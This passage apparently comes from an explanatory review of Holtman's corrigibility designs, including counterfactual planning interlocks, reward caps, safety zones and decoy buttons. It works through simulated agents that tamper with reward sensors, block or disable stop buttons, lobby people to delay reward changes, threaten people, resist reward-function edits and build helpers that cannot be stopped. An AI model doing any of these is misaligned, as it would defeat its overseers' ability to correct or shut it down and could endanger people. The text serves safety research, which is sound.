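Perhaps no general rule can settle such cases, because the right translation depends on what the person would want after learning the truth. Someone who finds out that there are no ghosts may transfer the concern to the living or give it up. Still, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that people could continue to act after discovering that they are made of atoms, and tentatively suggests that AI systems might also cope with such a change.

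### Holtman's paperclip counter

Holtman's planners also need a link between the planning model and the things their owners care about. If an agent has limited sensors, its learning system may represent the world in a format of its own that people can't read. Holtman therefore connects the two at the sensors. A function $sr$ extracts the sensor readings from a state of the actual world, and the designer writes a matching function $srp$ that extracts predicted readings from a state of the planning model. For every state and every action, Holtman requires that

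$$P\big(sr(S_0^W)\approx srp(S_0^M)\big)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(sr(S_1^W)\approx srp(S_1^M)\big)=1.$$

$S_0$ is the present state and $S_1$ is the state after the action. $W$ stands for the actual world and $M$ for the planning model. The reward function scores the predicted readings, and the designer can write it without knowing how the rest of the planning model works.

In Holtman's example, the owners want paperclips. A sensor in the factory counts new paperclips and sends the count to the agent's computer, which stores it in *input registers*, memory that holds incoming signals. The reward is the predicted content of those registers at the next step. If the planning model is accurate enough to include the sensor and the computer, the agent can increase the predicted reward by making paperclips, by altering the sensor to send higher counts, or by writing a huge number straight into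 the registers. As with the input terminal, the possible reward from tampering is so large that tampering has a higher expected reward than making paperclips, even if it will probably fail.

A planning model can satisfy the matching condition perfectly while the agent plans to tamper, because if the agent rewires the sensor, the real and predicted readings both jump. The condition ensures that the reward function correctly refers to the readings, but not that it refers to paperclips. In the terms of the earlier table, the agent values its observations. Unlike the agent that edits its memory, it wants the registers to hold a high number, whatever it believes about them.

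The power interlock would stop the agent as soon as its planning model contained a plausible way to get such a large reward. Holtman also wants to make tampering less attractive in the first place, so he caps the reward at a level $M$, slightly above the most paperclips the agent could be expected to make in one step:

$$R=\min(M,\ \text{predicted count}).$$

No plan can then be worth more than $M/(1-\gamma)$. If $M$ is 5,000 (Holtman's figure), the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent makes 4,000 paperclips a round, honest production is worth 400,000 and no plan is worth more than 500,000. If tampering is certain to succeed but nothing counts as production while the agent works on it, the agent will prefer it to honest production only if it takes 22 rounds or fewer. A cap closer to 4,000 would also discourage tampering that takes fewer rounds, but it would leave the agent with little reason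 to improve its methods. Holtman suggests letting the owners adjust the cap through the input terminal.

Holtman considers a planning model that people can read, which lists physical objects and their positions. The designer could then reward the agent for the number of paperclips on the predicted list, much as Hibbard proposed. Rewiring the sensor would not increase the reward, because the present model predicts no extra paperclips from doing so. Holtman warns that some sensor inputs might still make the learning system list objects in the wrong places, and the agent would then plan from a false starting point. The designer also has to identify which entries represent paperclips, and do so again if the learning system changes how it divides the world into objects.

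Deleting arrows from the planning model removed the agent's interest in its stop button, but this method doesn't work for the counter. When the reward depends only on the registers, actually making paperclips can raise it only through the sensor and the registers. Making the agent indifferent to the registers would also make it indifferent to paperclips. Holtman therefore leaves those paths in the planning model and adds physical protection for the sensor and the computer.

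## Would a capable agent undo the difference between model and world?

Physical barriers can keep an agent away from a sensor or a computer, but they don't answer a more general objection to planning in a false model. An agent capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to discover that its planning model is false and correct it. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent wants as much reward as it can get.
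2. The false planning model costs it reward in the actual world.
3. A capable agent will find this out.
4. It will therefore correct the model, or remove the interlock that the model leaves out.

The stop-button example seems to support the first three steps. The agent is rewarded for the number of units it makes, and it makes 18 on average when it could make 20 by blocking the button. After a few hundred runs, its record contains enough information to work this out.

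Holtman finds the argument "somewhat compelling" but wrong, because it treats two agents as one. The reward function belongs to the planning diagram, and only the imagined agent in that diagram maximises it. The machine in the actual world only carries out the imagined agent's next action. If we describe the machine as having a goal, the goal that fits its behaviour is to do whatever its program prescribes, which it already does perfectly.

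Suppose the agent can spend round 1 repairing its planning model by restoring the arrow from the button to production. It evaluates this option using its current model, in which pressing the button does not stop production. Repairing is worth 20 because it uses up a round, and working is worth 30, so the agent works. It would refuse even a repair that took no time if it correctly predicted that the repaired program would spend round 1 blocking the button, because blocking wastes a round according to the current model.

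So the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow from the third. The agent may have enough information to see that its model is false, but no part of its program uses that information to choose a model. In his 2020 paper, Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". An official who hands out solar panel subsidies keeps granting them until the day the policy changes, even if the official knows the change is coming and agrees with it.

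He showed the same behaviour in a simulated car factory, where people replace a reward function that favours petrol cars with one that penalises them. The agent can predict the date of the change perfectly. Just before that date, it stops production to build extra petrol-car equipment that it never uses.

The simulation shows that perfect foresight is compatible with this kind of blindness. It doesn't show that a real machine would stay blind, because the simulator always runs the program Holtman specified. For a real machine, his reply to the argument from capability depends on three assumptions: the machine keeps running the same computation, its planning model gives it no reason to interfere with its own hardware, and the designer can keep the chosen falsehood in a model that is mostly learned.

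### Agents that can rewrite their reward function

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, dropped the assumption that an agent's reward function can't change. He made the function part of the world, so that the agent and anything else in the world could alter it. If the agent now has reward function $r$ and the rest of the world is in state $x$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

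$$\sum_{s,y}p(s,y\mid r,x,a)\,\big[r(x,y)+\gamma\,V_r(s,y)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's reward function at the next step, and $y$ is the next state of everything else. $V_r(s,y)$ is the value, according to the present function $r$, of what an agent with function $s$ would go on to do. The agent therefore foresees how a new function would change its behaviour, and judges that behaviour by its present function.

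The simulated factory earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After people press a button, a petrol car earns −2. The agent receives compensation for the change, so it has no reason to hasten or delay the press. At the third step, Holtman let the agent rewrite parts of its reward function. It was indifferent to raising the value of electric cars before the press from 1 to 1.5, since it would still build petrol cars. It refused to raise that value to 2 or more. It also refused to raise the value of petrol cars after the press to 1 or more, because it might then not switch to electric cars.

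This last refusal is relevant to the limits that Soares and colleagues found in 2015. According to Holtman, they concluded that an agent with utility indifference has no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. They also proved that the designs they considered did not ensure that an agent's successors would shut down when the button was pressed, and they left the problem open. Holtman attributes part of their result to the assumption that the reward function lies outside the changing world.

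In the three-round example, an incentive to preserve shutdown behaviour can come from the reward for standing still after a press. Suppose the new reward function gives 1 for each round of standing still and nothing for working. The compensation is then 18, and an agent that stands still ends with 10 + 18 + 2 = 30. If the agent had deleted its shutdown behaviour beforehand, it would keep working after the press, and that future would be worth 10 + 18 + 0 = 28 under its present reward function. At a 0.6 chance of a press, deleting the behaviour lowers the agent's expected total by 1.2 units. If standing still earns nothing, the compensation is 20 and the total is 30 either way, so the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour.

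A small competing reward can also overcome a weak incentive. In another simulation, an imaginary cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the compensation from its reward function. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and then lobbies people to delay the button press. When Holtman subtracts 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006.

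Such a large penalty may lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely events such as meteorite strikes. It also makes the agent easy to blackmail. If somebody threatens to alter the function unless the agent hands over two petrol cars, worth 4 points, handing them over is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 2,500 chance that the threat is real.

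Holtman proved that his compensated agent keeps its shutdown behaviour, but only in worlds that meet certain conditions. One is that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact. No design can work in a world where, for example, an animal chews through the computer's wiring and the agent can't prevent it. The simpler of his two designs also requires that nothing in the world react to which reward function the agent has, so the proof for that design doesn't cover worlds where people read the agent's program and treat the agent differently because of its reward function.

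These results apply to an agent with a true model and compensation. The interlock agent has no comparable reason to protect its stop mode, which is missing from its planning model.

### When the planning model includes the agent's hardware

Holtman accepts that an agent may learn how its own computer works. This is harmless unless, in the planning model, the agent's beliefs about its computer override the action it is considering.

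Suppose the prediction function of the three-round agent gives probability $w$ to the stop mode overruling any action the agent plans after a press. Working in round 1 is then worth

$$10+0.4\times 20+0.6\times 20\,(1-w)=30-12w.$$

Blocking the button is worth 20, so the agent blocks it once $w$ exceeds 5/6. If blocking took almost no time and lost the agent only 1 unit, it would be worth 29, and the agent would do it once $w$ exceeded 1/12. A small amount of self-knowledge in the wrong part of the model can therefore bring back the incentive that the designer removed.

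By Holtman's standard, such a prediction function is mistaken, because a prediction function should predict how the environment responds to an action if the agent takes it. But the agent can't discover the mistake from its own record, because it never works after a press.

Knowledge of the hardware can also lead an agent to damage it. Holtman's paperclip agent, whose reward depends on the predicted contents of its computer's input registers, may send a robot to change those registers directly. In the model, the parts between the input and output registers have no effect on the agent's later actions, since those actions come from the search for the best policy. The agent is therefore nearly indifferent to these parts. The robot might push them aside to reach the registers, destroying the interlock software.

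In that case, a capable agent would remove its interlock as a side effect of pursuing the reward from the registers, without ever correcting its planning model. The opposite error could protect the computer. Holtman points out in his 2020 paper that a learning system may come to model the computer as unchangeable by physical attack, and the agent then has no motive to attack it.

### Changing a model that is mostly learned

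A commenter on the interlock design objected that a designer may not be able to find the idea "I get turned off" in a learned model. Even if the designer deleted the idea, the agent might rediscover that people can turn it off. The model might also represent the idea in four unconnected ways, and the designer would have to find all of them.

Holtman answered that the designer writes the large-scale structure of the planning model by hand, and the learning system supplies only the details of how the environment changes. The handwritten part contains the false assumption that the agent keeps choosing actions after someone presses the button. So the designer doesn't have to find the button in the learned part, and the agent can know all about it. Holtman contrasted this with keeping the button secret, which would work only until a curious agent discovered it.

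The answer meets the objection for an interlock built into the agent's program, but not for a button that cuts the factory's power directly. It also depends on the learned part being accurate. If the agent wrongly learned that a button press would blow up the factory, it would again have a reason to prevent one.

The method also needs a planning model whose structure the designer can write. Holtman says designers can naturally adapt existing systems that plan with a learned model. Other systems learn directly which actions to take. In principle, a designer could train one of these by rewarding it for doing what a counterfactual planner would do, but Holtman warns the training might take impractically long. He considers the interlock agent easier, presumably because its interlocks only have to override the system's learned actions.

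### Other reasons to guard the button

Making an agent indifferent to being stopped removes one reason to interfere with its stop button, but doesn't give it a reason to preserve the button when interfering has other benefits. In Holtman's 2019 simulations, the factory agent could disable the button at the third step, and doing so also changed how many cars it made in that step. The agent left the button alone when disabling it would reduce output by 1 per cent, and was indifferent between disabling it and leaving it alone when output would stay the same. When output would rise by 1 per cent, the agent either disabled the button or pressed it.

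Coercion could provide a much stronger motive. Holtman imagines a paperclip agent that considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. In its planning model, the stop button doesn't work, but people believe it does, so they are more likely to give in if the agent first blocks their access to the button.

Suppose the three-round agent would gain 20 extra units if people gave in to a threat. They give in one time in ten if they can reach the button and nine times in ten if they can't. Threatening them without blocking the button is worth 30 + 2 = 32, and blocking it first is worth 20 + 18 = 38. So the agent blocks the button, even though a press does no harm in its planning model.

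If giving in were worth 50 units instead of 20, the best plan would be worth 65, so an agent with a power limit of 50 would stop before taking the first step. At 20 units, the plan's value stays below the limit. Holtman advises overseers to watch for attempts to seize the button and to press it first. If the agent predicts that they would always press it in time, it gains nothing by trying to seize it.

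The agent may also dismantle its terminal or computer for parts, whether or not it cares about the signals they carry. In all these cases, the planning model is still false in the way the designer intended, and the agent's motive comes from another part of the model.

### People who fight a broken terminal

A false assumption in the planning model can create a new motive. Holtman's 2020 simulations use the car factory again, this time with an input terminal through which people can replace the reward function. The factory runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, 10 electric cars, or 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby people. If it doesn't lobby, people switch to the new function after the sixth step. One round of lobbying delays the switch by $L$ steps, where $L$ is the agent's lobbying power.

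An agent without compensation lobbies whenever it can cause any delay. If $L$ is large enough, people never make the switch. The compensated agent, which Holtman later showed how to build as a counterfactual planner, never lobbies in this first world.

In the second world, people can also attack. If the agent is still building petrol cars after the switch, they conclude that the terminal has failed, and after three steps of this they disable the petrol equipment. The agent can lobby to delay the attack as well as the switch. The attack never happens in the simulated factory, because the agent obeys the new function at once. But the compensated agent plans as if its present function will last forever, so it plans for a future in which people use the terminal, it ignores them, and they attack. Delaying the switch would delay that attack, so the agent now has a reason to lobby.

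| Lobbying power $L$ | Without compensation, no attack possible | With compensation, no attack possible | With compensation, attack possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.2 | Lobbies | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Lobbies | Doesn't lobby | Lobbies |
| 1 and above | Lobbies | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |

The payoffs explain most of this pattern. For each round of lobbying, the agent makes one fewer petrol car and loses 2 points. After an attack, it could make only electric cars, for 10 points a step instead of 20, so delaying the attack by $L$ steps is worth $10L$ points before discounting. At $L=0.2$, the delay is worth no more than the 2 points lost. At higher values lobbying can be worthwhile, but when $L$ is below 1, each round delays the attack by less than one step. The agent then can't put off the attack forever by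 lobbying after the switch, so it gains by starting earlier. When $L$ is 1 or more, it expects it can keep delaying the attack after the switch, so it has no need to start before then.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. The reason is less reassuring, as the powerful agent leaves people alone now only because it plans to manipulate them later. It never does so in these simulations because the switch gives it a new goal first. Different costs or delays could produce a different pattern.

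Another of Holtman's proposals is for people who can read and edit the planning model to give its imaginary inhabitants powerful weapons or allies, so that the agent expects to lose any fight. Given the results above, this might make the terminal agent more dangerous, since it would have even more reason to delay an attack by those inhabitants. Holtman suggests instead removing some of people's real weapons from the planning model, so that the agent can't prepare for them.

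### Successors without interlocks

An agent that leaves its own interlock alone may still build a machine without one. Suppose the three-round agent can spend round 1 building a helper that makes 10 units in each remaining round, and can choose whether to connect it to the stop button. The agent's planning model omits its own stop mode but includes the helper as part of the environment, so the agent correctly predicts how a press would affect the helper.

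| Plan for round 1 | Agent's own units in the model | Helper's units in the model | Model value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Build a helper that the button stops | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Build a helper that the button doesn't stop | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The agent builds the helper that nobody can stop. It has no incentive to escape its own stop button, but building the helper undoes much of the protection that the button gave people. A power limit of 50 wouldn't prevent this, because the agent expects only 40 units. Holtman says that the limit counts the combined power of the agent and its helpers, so it may stop the agent before the agent finishes building a very powerful helper. But if their combined power passes the limit only after the helper starts running, the interlock stops the agent and leaves the helper running.

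In Holtman's 2019 simulations, the factory agent had a similar choice. For the same cost, it could build a second petrol-car line that obeyed its stop signal or one that never stopped. Without compensation, the agent built the line it could stop, because it took account of the penalty for petrol cars after the button press. With full compensation, it was indifferent between the two. When Holtman reduced the compensation by 10 per cent, the agent chose the line it could stop but also began to lobby a little.

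He got better results by penalizing the agent heavily for losing the ability to earn a minimum reward after a press. The agent then built the line it could stop and didn't lobby. But this remedy covers only helpers that affect the reward. It wouldn't prevent the agent from building an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars.

Holtman also expects agents to often want control over their helpers, because they may need to reassign them later. Society could encourage this by making components with a stop function cheaper than those without one. In his 2020 paper, however, Holtman notes that building an unstoppable helper can be a winning move in some competitive situations. He considers the general problem of stopping every helper unsolved.

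### Caps, safety zones and decoys

Because the agent still has some motives to tamper with hardware, the hardware needs physical protection. Holtman would put the computer in its own building, some distance from the factory, and leave five metres of mostly empty space around it. If sensors detect anything entering this *safety zone*, they alert people and send the computer a signal that lowers the agent's reward. The agent also stops taking random exploratory actions while the signal is on.

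The cap on rewards makes it possible to choose a large enough penalty. If $M$ is the cap on each round's reward and $B$ is the most that any plan can then earn, Holtman sets the reward to

$$R=\min(M,\ \text{predicted count})-\beta B\times\text{breach},$$

where "breach" is 1 if the sensors detect an intrusion and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With the earlier figures, $B$ is 500,000. If $\beta$ is 200, one detected breach costs 100 million. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding detection then has an expected penalty of 1 million, twice the most that any plan could earn.

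A much larger penalty could backfire, as it did for the agent that had to protect its reward function. The agent might stop making paperclips and instead build defences around the safety zones, which could endanger passers-by.

Holtman therefore adds a decoy button, in its own safety zone, for an agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors. Pressing the button gives more reward than any tampering could. The penalty for a detected breach of this zone is larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that can fool the sensors should press the button first, which triggers an interlock that stops the agent. The planning model leaves out this interlock, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand.

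Designers can also make the stop button harder to disable. In Holtman's 2019 design, the agent keeps running only while it receives signed messages from a control centre, and people stop it by withholding them. To get around this safeguard, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

These penalties work only if the agent predicts them correctly. Holtman imagines an agent that plans to paint pink polka dots on a robot and send it into the computer building. The agent has never seen the sensors respond to such a robot, and its learning system wrongly predicts only a 0.027 per cent chance of detection per round. The penalty for detection is 100 million, so the agent expects to lose 27,000 on a one-round visit. Successful tampering could be worth up to 100,000 more than honest production at 4,000 paperclips a round, so the agent goes ahead. In Holtman's story, the intrusion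 corrupts the agent's software, which then makes the factory explode.

He considers this mistake very unlikely. Designers could estimate its probability in simulations, because the physics of a robot entering a building is fairly simple. He worries more about an agent that speeds up production and fails to predict that the change will cause an explosion twenty minutes later. The risk is even harder to estimate for an agent that works with people, because people also learn and change their behaviour in response to the agent.

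Holtman therefore does not claim to have proved that the risk is zero. However many protections a designer adds, one can always describe an unlikely prediction error that defeats them. In his 2021 paper, he concludes that policymakers will have to decide how much risk is acceptable given the expected benefits of using such an agent.
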